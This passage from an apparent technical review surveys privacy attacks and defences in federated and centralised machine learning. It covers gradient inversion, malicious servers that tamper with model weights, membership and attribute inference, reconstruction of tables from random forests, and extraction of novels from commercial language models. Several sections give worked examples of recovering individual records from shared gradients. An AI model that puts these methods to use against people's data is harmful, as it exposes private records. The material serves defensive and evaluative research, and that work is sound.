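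Training the encoders under the guarantee didn't close the gap. It usually raised the accuracy of the version with correlated noise by less than a percentage point, because the noise made the gradient estimates poor. In a separate test with an epsilon of 4, accuracy rose from 75.5% to 84.5% when the servers picked random batches and told the parties who was in them. Jin and colleagues give this only as a comparison, because the noise can be lowered only if the parties don't know who is in each batch.

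Longer training can also make a private model worse. Increasing training from 20 passes to 100 improved the unprotected model in the first row from 90.0% to 93.5%. The private model with an epsilon of 1 fell from 69.4% to 63.7%, because the servers had to spread the same privacy budget over five times as many steps.

Jin and colleagues attacked the finished models to find out which images had been in the training data. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 0.68 against the unprotected model and at most 0.52 against the private ones, with an epsilon of 8. This test matters mainly for outsiders, because the bank and the shop already know who was in the training data. The researchers didn't try to reconstruct features. The mathematical bound also covers reconstruction, but an epsilon of 8 is loose enough that it allows one customer's record to make a result almost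 3,000 times as likely.

The computation is slow, though much faster than running the whole network on shares. One batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images took 15 seconds with encoders trained on ImageNet and a fast local network between the servers. At that speed, 20 passes over the training set would take about 32 hours. Over a slower long-distance connection, they would take more than a week. These figures come from a single thread on a laptop and leave out the time the servers need to prepare random values in advance.

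None of this protects a customer who applies for a loan after training. The top model takes that person's activations as input, and if the shop sends them to the bank, the bank can try to invert them. The bank may know the encoder's weights, because anyone can download one of the two encoders used in these tests. To keep the activations from the bank, the companies would have to run predictions through the servers as well, but the bank could still use the resulting probabilities in the prediction attacks described earlier.

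### Training the encoder to resist a mock attacker

A differential privacy bound holds against every attack that fits its assumptions, including attacks not yet invented. Other defences have smaller drawbacks but have only been shown to withstand the attacks that researchers have tried. PRIVEE's disguise, for example, fails once the bank repeats its requests often enough. The most useful evidence therefore comes from adaptive tests, in which the attacker knows about the defence and adjusts to it.

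Sun, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Reconstruction Attack in Vertical Federated Learning*, had the passive party attack itself during training. The shop trains a mock decoder r to reconstruct its features x from its own activations z. It adjusts the decoder to reduce ‖r(z) − x‖², while adjusting the encoder to reduce

L − λ‖r(z) − x‖²

where L is the prediction loss and λ sets the weight given to privacy. The encoder therefore learns to help the bank's predictions while making the mock decoder fail. The bank trains as usual. Sun and colleagues added two further penalties, one that pushes the reconstructions towards random noise and one that reduces the statistical dependence between features and activations.

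The researchers tested this defence at ByteDance on more than 42 million advertising records. A media platform held people's viewing history, and an online retailer held their browsing history on its site and a record of who had bought something. To measure the leak, the researchers trained a new decoder on real pairs of activations and features. This is a demanding test because the decoder could learn from the defended activations.

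The defence added little privacy, raising the decoder's error by 9.5%, and noticeably lowered the model's score for ranking likely buyers, by 2.25%. Ordinary Gaussian noise on the activations, with a standard deviation of 12.5, gave a similar error and ranking score, although Sun and colleagues found the right amount of noise harder to set. With a standard deviation of 25 or more, the model did no better than chance.

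They attribute the similar errors to both methods pushing the reconstructions towards the average record. If the defended decoder did little more than predict the average, the undefended one can't have done much better, since its error was only about 9% lower. The platform's 64 activations may therefore have revealed little about most features even without a defence.

### Turning activations into bits

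In *HashVFL* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), each party sends only the signs of its activations. In the running example, the shop subtracts the batch average from each activation, then sends +1 if the result is positive and −1 if it is negative. The bank would learn that a customer's activation is above average, but not that it is 0.1.

The sign function is flat on either side of zero, so its gradient is zero and the encoder would normally stop learning. The shop avoids this by using the bank's gradient as if the sign function weren't there. The system also gives each possible label a fixed code and trains the parties to produce codes close to the one for the correct label.

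Qiu and colleagues assume a strong attacker, who follows the protocol but knows the shop's encoder and every customer's code. They report that HashVFL defends against reconstruction while the model keeps its performance on various kinds of data. Their claim that hashing blocks all attempts to recover the raw inputs because it is one-way is too strong. A cryptographic hash gives similar inputs unrelated codes, but this encoder has to give similar customers similar codes, or the bank couldn't learn from them.

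A bank that knows the encoder could also try every possible combination of customer features, much as it could hash every phone number. Ten yes-or-no features allow only 1,024 combinations, so the bank could compute the code for each one and keep those that match a customer's code. With 16 bits, there are 65,536 possible codes, so many combinations might have a unique code. The centring step adds to the risk, because Qiu and colleagues designed it to make each bit carry as much information as possible.

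Random flipping, which MindSpore's defence adds to this kind of rounding, can provide a formal privacy guarantee. If the shop flips each bit with a probability of 1/4, epsilon is about 1.1 for one bit but can reach 70 for a 64-bit code. To bring epsilon for the whole code down to 1, the shop would have to flip each bit 49.6% of the time, which leaves the bank with almost pure noise. Gaussian noise on activations has the same problem.

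### LightSplit's random projection

*LightSplit* (Cihangiroglu, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2026) discards part of the activations instead of perturbing them. Before training, the server draws a random matrix R with d rows and k columns, where d is the number of activations and k is much smaller. The columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The client multiplies its activations z by Rᵀ and sends the resulting k numbers, z̃ = Rᵀz. The server expands these to d numbers with Rz̃ or a small trained network.

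Suppose there are two activations, 0.8 and 0.3, and R has a single column, (0.6, 0.8). The client sends 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.72. The server expands this to (0.43, 0.58), the closest point to the real activations in the direction of R's column. Infinitely many other pairs would also give 0.72.

Compression requires only one extra multiplication by the client. For CIFAR-10 with five clients and 100 passes, 32-fold compression reduces the traffic between the parties from 153 to 5 gigabytes.

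According to the abstract, the model keeps more than 95% of its original accuracy at up to 32-fold compression. In the main test setting, it does so at 32-fold compression only for pictures of clothes. The table uses the better of the two ways of expanding the data.

| Dataset | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes (Fashion-MNIST) | 91.6% | 90.5% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.2% | 82.7% | 94.7% |
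| Traffic signs | 98.6% | 93.1% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5% | 52.5% | 88.3% |

Cihangiroglu and colleagues tested privacy with SDAR, the attack that trains a substitute encoder and a decoder on similar images. The attacker knew R and applied the same projection to its substitute encoder, so the attack was partly adapted to the defence. They also propose a penalty that makes the activations of records with the same label more similar. The shop doesn't know the labels, so only the results without this penalty apply to the shop.

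Their main results are for a server that doesn't know the labels either. At a shallow cut, 32-fold compression reduced the structural similarity of its reconstructions from 0.83 to 0.35. The bank does have the labels, and the researchers tested this case too:

| Compression | Shallow cut: MSE | Similarity | Deep cut: MSE | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.009 | 0.79 | 0.022 | 0.57 |
| 8-fold | 0.017 | 0.50 | 0.032 | 0.34 |
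| 16-fold | 0.020 | 0.42 | 0.029 | 0.33 |
| 32-fold | 0.023 | 0.38 | 0.038 | 0.25 |

The reconstructions are clearly worse, but their error is still below the 0.06 or so that always guessing the average colour would give, so the attacker still learns something about individual images. Labels made a large difference at the deep cut. A server without them had an error of 0.100 at 32-fold compression, which is worse than guessing the average colour.

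The most demanding test used a decoder trained on the client's real images and their compressed activations. Cihangiroglu and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on what could leak, because the server in their setting never sees the images. A bank that collects order histories from its own staff could train such a decoder, though on far fewer examples. At 32-fold compression, the signal-to-noise ratio of the reconstructed images fell from 28.0 to 16.3 decibels. The lower figure corresponds to an error of about 0.024.

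UnSplit, the attack that needs only the encoder's architecture, produced plain black pictures against LightSplit. Its error was almost the same at every level of compression, which suggests that the attack itself broke down. This is weaker evidence of protection than a working attack failing because compression had removed the information it needed. The accuracy tests also used different networks from the SDAR tests, so the results don't show both the accuracy and the privacy in any single model.

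Cihangiroglu and colleagues say that projection alone offers limited protection, that LightSplit provides no formal guarantee, and that formal results for such projections require added noise and a single release. Projection also roughly preserves the distances between activations, so the bank can still see which customers resemble one it knows. LightSplit also doesn't defend against a malicious server. Its developers leave that to detectors run by the client, but the detectors discussed earlier need labels that the shop doesn't have.

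The LightSplit experiments used only images, and a table may need much stronger compression. If the shop has ten features and an encoder with 100 outputs, 8-fold compression still leaves 12 numbers per customer. If the encoder is linear, the bank could normally work out all ten features from those numbers once it knows the features of ten suitable customers. At 32-fold compression the shop would send only three numbers. These could not determine ten independent features, but they could still reveal one exactly if the encoder relied mainly on it.

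## How much do shared gradients reveal in horizontal federated learning?

A server that follows the protocol can recover exact records from the gradients of some simple networks, including the kind companies often use for tabular data. Gradients from modern image models reveal much less. A server that tampers with the model can recover thousands of records, although clients have ways to detect the tampering.

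In the earlier example of the two regional banks, the server sends them the whole model in each round of training and receives a gradient for every weight. In a basic vertical system, the shop shares neither its encoder's weights nor their gradients. But a horizontal gradient usually covers a batch of customers, and it doesn't include their IDs.

### Dividing one gradient by another

The simplest leak comes from a dense layer with a bias. Output i is zᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ, where x stands for one customer's features, wᵢ for the weights and bᵢ for the bias. Write cᵢ for ∂L/∂zᵢ, the effect of this output on the loss. As in the shop's encoder, each weight's gradient is cᵢ times the feature it multiplies. The bias doesn't multiply a feature, so its gradient is just cᵢ:

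∂L/∂bᵢ = cᵢ and ∂L/∂wᵢ = cᵢ x

Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives x. If the bias gradient is 0.5 and the weight gradients are 0.2 and 0.35, the customer's features are 0.4 and 0.7. The server can do this without any example data, as long as the bias gradient isn't zero. The heartbeat system described earlier leaked its activations through the same kind of division.

A batch mixes customers together, because the server receives only the sum or average of their gradients:

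| | Bias gradient | Weight gradients | Result of the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| First customer | 0.5 | 0.2, 0.35 | 0.4, 0.7 |
| Second customer | 0.3 | 0.24, 0.03 | 0.8, 0.1 |
| Both together | 0.8 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.55, 0.475 |

Averaging would halve all the gradients in the last row but leave the result unchanged. The server gets a weighted average of the two customers, which describes neither of them. If the data were photographs, it would be obvious that two had been merged, but in a table, 0.55 and 0.475 look like an ordinary customer's values.

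Many networks undo some of this mixing because their dense layers use the ReLU function, which replaces negative outputs with zero. If an output is negative for a customer, that customer contributes nothing to that output's gradients. If an output is positive for only one customer in the batch, the division reveals that customer's data exactly.

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) showed in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* that recovering one customer's features can help the server recover another's. Suppose one output is positive only for the first customer above, and another is positive for both customers. The server recovers the first customer's features, works out the label, and calculates what this customer contributed to the second output's gradients. Subtracting that contribution leaves a bias gradient of 0.3 and weight gradients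 of 0.24 and 0.03, which reveal the second customer's features.

Without this subtraction, customers with typical features have some protection. Each output divides the customers with a flat boundary, which cannot separate someone in the middle from everyone else. Once the server has removed the customers at the edges, those who were in the middle are left at the edges, where a boundary can separate them.

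This attack works with an honest-but-curious server. It recovered between 94% and 100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128, and all 64 records in a batch of tabular data. But it requires a model whose first layer is dense with ReLU, and a client that sends the gradient of a single training step. Networks for tabular data often start with a dense layer, but image models rarely do.

### Searching for data that fit the gradient

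Most research on image models uses gradient matching instead. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, introduced the method at a time when many people assumed gradients were safe to share. The attacker starts with a random input x̃ and a random label ỹ, calculates the gradient they would produce, and adjusts them to minimise

‖∇L(x̃, ỹ) − g‖²

where g is the gradient the client sent and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights. As the two gradients converge, the invented picture usually comes to resemble the real one.

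On four image datasets, the attack's mean squared error was below 0.03, compared with more than 0.2 for an earlier method. It also reconstructed sentences from the gradients of the language model BERT, with a few wrong words. But the experiments used image models modified to be easier to attack, with a smoother function in place of ReLU, no steps that skip pixels, and random, untrained weights.

Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, extended the attack to trained networks and larger pictures. They compared the directions of the two gradients and ignored their lengths. They also added the penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels that UnSplit later used. With g(x̃) for the gradient of the invented picture, the attacker minimises

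1 − g(x̃)·g / (‖g(x̃)‖ ‖g‖) + λ TV(x̃)

The first two terms sum to zero when both gradients point the same way. Geiping and colleagues concluded that averaging over several pictures or training steps doesn't protect users. Other researchers later adapted gradient matching to vertical systems in an attack called CAFE.

### Modern image models mostly resist

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, which they have since revised. They judge that an honest-but-curious server is unlikely to reconstruct pictures from the gradients of modern, performance-optimised classifiers and object detectors, even when the gradient comes from a single picture.

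They made the attack easier by giving the attacker the correct labels, each client's own update, and the gradient of one training step. They also looked for especially vulnerable pictures. The table shows the results for clients that train in the usual way. All the tests used one picture at a time except those on ResNet-18, which used batches of 16.

| Model | Pictures | What the attacker recovered |
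|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | ImageNet | Rough shapes and colours |
| SwinV2-T and ConvNeXt-T | ImageNet | Faint traces of overall colour |
| MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | Almost pure noise |
| YOLOv8-nano, RetinaNet and DETR (detectors) | COCO street and household scenes | Noise or weak overall colour |
| Swin-T and SwinV2-T, adapted for small pictures | CIFAR-10 | Accurate pictures |
| ResNet-18, normalising before each convolution | CIFAR-10 | Recognisable content |
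| ResNet-18, normalising after each convolution | CIFAR-10 | Nothing meaningful |

Adding a second picture to the batch was enough to defeat the attack on Swin-T, the most vulnerable of the ImageNet models.

The two versions of ResNet-18 have the same size and depth, and differ mainly in where they normalise. Batch normalisation rescales the numbers inside a network using the mean and variance of the current batch, so the gradient depends on the private pictures in a more complicated way. This seems to make the gradient harder to match. When clients used fixed averages instead, the attack succeeded against the resistant ResNet-18 and recovered faint structure from YOLOv8-nano, but few clients would train that way.

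Valadi and colleagues took care to rule out a weak attack as the explanation. Clients often send back the running averages that their normalisation layers keep. By default, each new average is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the current batch's average. The server sent out the old average, so it can calculate the batch's exact value. If a running mean rises from 2.0 to 2.1, the batch's mean was 10 × 2.1 − 9 × 2.0 = 3.0. The attack then favours pictures that would produce the same values.

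In another test, the attack started from the real picture with some noise added, as if the attacker already knew roughly what it looked like. For three of the five classifiers, in versions adapted to CIFAR-10, the final picture was no better than this starting point. This suggests that many different pictures fit the gradient about equally well, so a better search probably wouldn't help much.

The researchers tested only one picture in each setting. They chose the ImageNet picture because it was vulnerable on Swin-T, and this choice may have made the other models look safer. They also judged success partly by eye. For ResNet-18, structural similarity was 0.054 in a case they count as a success and 0.041 in one they count as a failure. They caution that many hospitals use small networks and low-resolution pictures, similar to the set-ups that leaked. Five of the seven researchers work for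 Scaleout Systems, which develops federated learning software.

The findings don't cover attackers who have learned what private pictures tend to look like. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) describes how such an attacker can use an image generator trained on public data. The attacker adjusts the generator's input numbers, which are far fewer than the picture's pixels, and this limits the search to realistic images. Valadi and colleagues acknowledge that GradViT, an earlier attack with a learned prior, reconstructed full-size ImageNet pictures from vision transformers, the model family that includes ViT-B/16.

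The study also leaves out tables, text and malicious servers. *SPEAR++* (2025) mentions earlier attacks that recover text exactly by ruling out wrong sequences of words.

### Attacks that recover whole batches

Several recent attacks report far better results than gradient matching, under different assumptions:

| Attack | Server | Network | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPEAR++ | Honest-but-curious | Dense layers with ReLU | Small photographs | All tested batches of 150 recovered, with 4,000 outputs per layer |
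| VGIA | Malicious, changes the weights | Dense layers with ReLU | Mainly tables | All 2,048 census records recovered in 11 rounds |
| ARES | Malicious, changes the weights | Small four-layer networks | Images, text and audio | Near-exact pictures from batches of 64 |

SPEAR++ uses the pattern of zeros that ReLU creates. For a batch, the table of weight gradients is

G = C Xᵀ

where X holds one customer in each column. C has a row for each output and a column for each customer, and contains their values of cᵢ. The server knows G but not C or X, and infinitely many pairs of tables have the same product. ReLU makes about half the entries in the real C zero, and wrong answers rarely have so many zeros. The server therefore searches for weighted sums that produce a lot of them, much as the bank searched the shop's activations for columns of zeros and ones.

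The original SPEAR took exponentially longer as batches grew, and became impractical at around 25 records. The new version uses a faster search and also works when clients train for several steps before sending an update. But the attack requires a batch no larger than the number of features. This is easy to satisfy for photographs with 3,072 pixel values, but a bank with 20 features per customer could rule out the attack by using batches of more than 20 records.

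*No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces VGIA, an attack for tabular data, where a server can't easily recognise a wrong reconstruction. The malicious server gives every first-layer output the same weights w but a different bias. Each customer then has a single score, w·x, and an output is positive only for customers whose score exceeds the threshold set by that output's bias.

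Suppose three customers have scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. An output with a threshold of 0.4 is positive for the last two, and an output with a threshold of 0.6 is positive only for the last. The server sets the later layers so that each customer affects both outputs in a known proportion. It rescales the gradients and subtracts one set from the other, which leaves only the contribution of the customer who scored 0.5. The usual division then gives that customer's features.

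To check that a slice between two thresholds contains only one customer, the server divides it further in the next round and changes the network's final weights. If the slice contains one customer, the new gradients are a scaled copy of the old ones. If it contains several, the proportions in which they contribute to the gradients change, so the new gradients are no longer a scaled copy. The server can therefore check which reconstructed records are correct without seeing any real ones.

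Diana and colleagues tested this on US census data with a network that had 1,000 outputs in its first layer. The attack recovered all 2,048 records in 11 rounds and produced no false ones. It also recovered the label, each person's income. The attacker had no example data and knew only the range of each feature. But the client used all its records in every round. The search would probably be harder if a bank drew a new random batch each round.

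Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, attack networks in which other layers come before the dense one. Dividing the gradients of a later dense layer reveals its inputs, which are activations and not the original picture. ARES reconstructs the picture from these activations by looking for a simple explanation. A photograph is mostly smooth, so a few wave patterns can describe most of it. Write x = Ψα, where Ψ contains the patterns and α says how much of each to use. If the earlier layers turn x into roughly μ(Wx + b), the attacker looks for the α that minimises

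‖α‖₁ + ‖h − μ(WΨα + b)‖₂

Here h is the activations, and μ allows for the effect of ReLU. The first term sums the sizes of the entries in α, which favours explanations with few patterns, and the second favours a good fit to the activations. The server makes this possible by giving the first layer random weights and setting the later convolutional layers to pass their input unchanged.

On CIFAR-10, the average signal-to-noise ratio was above 90 decibels for batches of 64 and 37 for batches of 256. Pictures reconstructed at 90 decibels are practically identical to the originals. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than Gong and colleagues suggest. They equate a mean squared error of 0.25 with 54 decibels, which is correct only if pixel values run from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, it would be 6 decibels. This doesn't affect the measured results, but the guarantee can't explain them.

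### Catching a malicious server

Clients in a horizontal system can inspect the model the server sends them to train. To detect VGIA, a bank could check whether all the outputs in the first layer have the same weights. It could also look for layers that pass their input along unchanged, as in ARES. A tampered model may also predict badly, and each bank, unlike the shop, can test this alone.

*No More Guessing* assumes that clients apply the server's weights without checking them. *TIGER* (2026), an attack on transformers, assumes an honest server, which it considers more realistic because clients who audit the model may detect tampering. A hospital training with a server it doesn't fully trust should automate such checks, since checking millions of weights by hand in every round is impractical.

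### Adding up updates before the server sees them

Secure aggregation hides each client's update from the server and reveals only the sum. Suppose three banks have gradients of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.1 for a particular weight. In a common version, each pair of banks agrees on a secret number, which one adds and the other subtracts:

| | True gradient | Secret numbers | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
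| First bank | 0.5 | +7, +4 | 11.5 |
| Second bank | 0.3 | −7, +9 | 2.3 |
| Third bank | −0.1 | −4, −9 | −13.1 |
| Sum | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

The secret numbers cancel out, so the server gets the right sum and learns nothing else. Real systems draw these numbers from a huge range so that no single message reveals anything.

To an honest-but-curious server, the sum looks like a gradient from one large batch. Ten banks with 32 customers each would produce a batch of 320, larger than any SPEAR++ recovered in its tests. Three banks with 50 each would produce a batch of 150, a size SPEAR++ could recover when the data were photographs and the network was wide enough. If the attack worked, the server would have the records but wouldn't know which bank each came from.

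With only two banks, secure aggregation doesn't protect them from each other, because each can subtract its own update from the sum to get the other's.

A malicious server can also separate clients' contributions to the summed gradients by sending each client a different model. Gong and colleagues did this with ten clients, using a technique from an earlier attack called LOKI. Each client's model had the malicious weights in a different place and zeros elsewhere, so the clients' contributions to the important gradients stayed separate in the sum the server received. The reconstructed pictures averaged 53.7 decibels for a combined batch of 320 and 51.9 for one of 640. The clients could prevent this by comparing short digital fingerprints of their models before training.

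### Adding noise to gradients

Clients can also add noise to their gradients. They need less noise than the shop does because each gradient covers a whole batch, but the amounts researchers tested often reduced accuracy considerably or failed to stop the attack.

In Zhu, Liu and Han's experiments, adding noise with a variance of 0.001 to the gradients lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 76.3% to 73.3%, and the attacker could still recognise the pictures. A variance of 0.01 stopped the attack but reduced accuracy to 45.3%. They preferred pruning, which sets the smallest gradients to zero, and found that pruning more than 20% of the gradients stopped the attack.

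Later attacks worked despite much heavier pruning. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) compared defences on CIFAR-10. The table gives the structural similarity between the reconstructed and real pictures for basic gradient matching and for CI-Net, a newer attack that uses a generative network.

| Defence | Model accuracy | Gradient matching | CI-Net |
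|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| Pruning 90% of the gradients | 89.7% | 0.03 | 0.85 |
| Noise, scale 0.001 | 87.1% | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| Noise, scale 0.004 | 85.1% | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| NODE, Ren and Zhang's method | 90.3% | 0.03 | 0.24 |

CI-Net shows that gradients keep most of their information after pruning, even though pruning looks like an excellent defence when tested only against the older attack. CI-Net's scores probably exaggerate the danger to modern systems, because Ren and Zhang replaced ReLU with a smooth function, which they acknowledge makes the models easier to attack.

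Their defence, NODE, adds noise only at right angles to the true gradient, so that training still moves in roughly the right direction. They claim that under certain conditions it gives the same differential privacy guarantee as ordinary noise. This can't be correct, because NODE adds noise in fixed proportion to the gradient's length. In the version shown, a gradient of length 1 always becomes one of length 5. If changing one customer's record raised the true length to 1.1, the result would always have length 5.5, and anyone who knew this ratio could tell the two cases apart with certainty. NODE may still hinder existing attacks, but it doesn't limit what future ones could reveal.

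SPEAR++ also produced good reconstructions of 88% of batches of 150 when the noise was roughly a tenth of the typical gradient. ARES recovered pictures at about 20 decibels with an epsilon of 10, and Gong and colleagues found that a stricter setting sharply reduced the model's accuracy.

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, propose keeping part of the model secret instead. Each client uses a second network to generate most of the model's weights from a private set of numbers. The client shares only this second network, so the server doesn't know the model that processed the data. This gives a horizontal client something like the shop's private encoder, and the defence would have to withstand attackers who build substitutes for the hidden parts.

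### A Swedish hospital pilot

Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. In a 2023 report, the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection concluded that the local model weights might contain sensitive information. It said that gradient inversion was not easy, but could let one participant reconstruct the other's private information. Valadi and colleagues say this is why the project was not extended.

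They say the Swedish regulatory position has since shifted, and that officials now present federated learning as a way to share data responsibly if organisations assess the risks properly. But their source is a 2026 government inquiry, not the privacy authority, so it doesn't show that the authority has changed its view of the pilot.

Valadi and colleagues see the case as a warning against abandoning useful projects over exaggerated fears. But the hospitals' data was in tables, while the new evidence that gradients are hard to invert comes from images. The authority's concern about the other participant also seems reasonable, because with only two hospitals, averaging their updates wouldn't hide either hospital's update from the other. Whether a hospital could reconstruct any patient's data would depend on the network, the number of patients behind each update and how long each hospital trained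 before sending it.

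## What does centralised training expose, and to whom?

If the shop gives its columns to the bank unencrypted, the bank can read every purchase without an attack. Outsiders may also learn something about the purchases by stealing the table or studying the finished model.

### Trusting the collector

The shop has to rely on rules and on the bank's security. A contract can limit how the bank uses the data and require it to delete them afterwards. The law also holds the collector responsible. According to *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026), the provider of a clinical model is the "controller" under the GDPR for decisions about training and deployment, and must reduce the privacy risks. The bank can also restrict which employees see the table, but none of these measures avoids keeping a complete copy in one place.

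Equifax, a US credit bureau, held such a pooled table, because lenders send credit bureaus their customers' borrowing records. In March 2017 the company received a warning about a critical software flaw but failed to patch one of its systems. Attackers used the flaw to take data on about 147 million people, including names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers. In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with US authorities. In a vertical system, someone who broke into the bank would find the shop's activations and would still have to invert them to recover the shop's features.

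The collector may also use the data for new purposes. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* discusses a case in which patient data meant for medical research were later used in general-purpose models.

### Was this person in the training data?

Models are often slightly more confident about records they were trained on. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a person's record enters it into the model and checks whether the confidence is unusually high. This reveals only that the person was in the training data, but if everyone in the data had cancer, the attacker can infer that this person did too.

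Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured this risk for individual patients. They used seven clinical datasets, including X-rays, heart recordings and emergency department records, and trained 200 models on each. Every model saw a random half of the patients, so each record had about 100 models that had trained on it and 100 that hadn't. If the (rescaled) confidence scores have means m₁ and m₀ in the two groups, and standard deviations s₁ and s₀, the attack's score for that record is

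Φ((m₁ − m₀) / √(s₁² + s₀²))

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With means of 3 and 2 and standard deviations of 1, the score is 0.76. If the standard deviations are only 0.3, it is 0.99.

Averaged over all records, the attack did little better than guessing, but every dataset contained a few patients for whom it was nearly perfect. Larger models exposed more of these patients. On photographs of skin conditions, the share of patients with a score of at least 0.95 rose from zero for the smallest model to one in ten for the largest. Small groups were often at greater risk. In the emergency records, the share of patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, was more than twice as high among the most vulnerable 1% of records as in the whole dataset. Knolle and colleagues point out that federated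 learning does not protect against this attack, because it needs only the finished model.

*TabPATE* (2026) tested models that receive a table of labelled examples each time they make a prediction. On German Credit, a public loan dataset, an attack that tried to identify who was in the table scored 0.66. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of outsiders, it found 4.7% of the people in the table. After the attacker added 20 mislabelled copies, it found 99.8%. A shop that contributes records to a pooled table could add such copies, but someone who only queries the model could not.

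Even a low false-alarm rate matters when few of the people an attacker checks were in the data. If the attacker without planted copies checked 10,000 people, 100 of whom were in the table, they would correctly flag about five people and wrongly flag 99. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) examines a leading attack and concludes that researchers have overstated its success, both for this reason and because many test models were overfitted. It recommends standard measures against overfitting as strong protection that doesn't reduce accuracy.

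Knolle and colleagues took such measures and still found highly vulnerable patients, so good average protection doesn't mean every patient is well protected. But an attacker would have to identify those patients, which could require training many models for comparison. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) lists one attack that needs up to 999. Knolle and colleagues also tried a less demanding attack on two public chest X-ray models, using a single existing model for comparison. It scored 0.61 and 0.65 across all patients, but the members and non-members came from different hospitals, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

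### Inferring a missing attribute

In attribute inference, an attacker who knows all but one feature of a record uses the model to infer the missing one. In a common version, the attacker also knows the true outcome. They run the model with each possible value of the missing feature and favour the value for which the model's confidence in that outcome is highest.

Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, added a way to pick the most vulnerable groups. Their attacker measures how much the model's confidence changes with the missing feature in each group, and targets the groups where the change suggests a close link between the feature and the outcome. They compared this attack with imputation, which needs example records but not the model, and let each method choose its own targets.

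| Data and targets | Attack on the model | Imputation from matching data | Imputation from mismatched data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census income), everyone | 70.0% | 74.5% | 65.1% |
| Adult, most vulnerable 10% | 81.6% | 81.5% | 65.2% |
| Census 2019, everyone | 62.6% | 65.4% | 63.0% |
| Census 2019, most vulnerable 5% | 73.3% | 66.9% | 64.3% |

Kabir and colleagues argue that real attackers rarely have matching data, so the advantage over mismatched data shows that the model leaks. The attacker does learn something from the model, but probably more about groups than about individuals. On the Adult data, an attacker with a good sample of the population did just as well without the model. In the 2019 census test, the researchers had set the strength of the link between marital status and income separately for each state. The attack found the states with the strongest links, and a resident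 who wasn't in the training data would probably have been about as exposed as one who was.

They also report 100% accuracy in inferring the missing feature, sex, for the most vulnerable 1% of patients in Texas hospital data. The attacker used the admitting diagnosis to help choose its targets. Being admitted to give birth reveals a patient's sex without the model, so this result may be weak evidence that the model leaks it.

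*Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) explains the distinction with a smoker called Rick, whose insurer raises his premiums after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. The study would have reached the same conclusion without Rick's data, so it harmed him but didn't violate his privacy. By the same test, inverting a customer's activations is a breach, because the bank learns something it could compute only from that customer's record.

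To separate the two effects, researchers can run the same attack on people who weren't in the training data. Only the extra accuracy on people who were in it counts as a leak. Results can mislead without this comparison, as *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) illustrates with a dispute over US census statistics. John Abowd of the Census Bureau said that an attacker could correctly reconstruct the records of 46% of the population from published tables. Ruggles and Van Riper then produced reconstructions of similar quality by assigning attributes at random from national statistics.

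### Recovering whole records

Some models contain enough detail to rebuild the training table. Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset*, rebuilt the tables used to train random forests, using only information that common software libraries make available. These libraries can store how many training records of each class reached the end of each path through a tree. If a table has two yes-or-no features and one tree tests both, these counts reveal every record in the table, but not whose record it is. With more features, each tree reveals only part of the table, and the attacker searches for a table that fits all the trees.

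Reconstructing training data from a forest of decision trees is NP-hard, like finding yes-or-no columns in activations, but Ferry and colleagues did it at scale. They recovered complete tables when every tree had trained on all the records, even from forests with few trees. They still recovered most of the data when each tree had trained on a random sample of the records. An attacker needs the forest itself, so a bank that keeps it private and returns only predictions avoids this attack.

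Language models can also reproduce their training data. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), researchers gave four commercial models the opening of a book and tried to get the rest. They recovered two entire novels almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though in most tests the text diverged from the original after part of the first chapter. Famous novels appear in many places online, whereas a customer's record would normally appear in a training set once, so these results are little evidence of how easily someone could extract a purchase history. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) adds that tests of text extraction also need a baseline, which is how often a model reproduces passages it never trained on. In one comparison, capable models reproduced such passages about as often as training passages, because they were copying from the prompt.

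### Adding noise to a sum

A trusted collector can train with differential privacy on its own. In each step, it clips the gradients of a random batch, adds them up and adds noise to the total. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) names Google and Meta among the companies that have used this method. Visa's researchers needed three servers to carry out the same step in a vertical system.

This adds less noise to the result than adding noise to each record would, as a small example shows. Suppose 1,000 customers each have a spending value between 0 and 1, and we want to publish the mean with an epsilon of 1 and a δ of 1 in 100,000. By the formula given earlier, the noise needs a standard deviation of about 4.85 times the most that one customer can change the mean.

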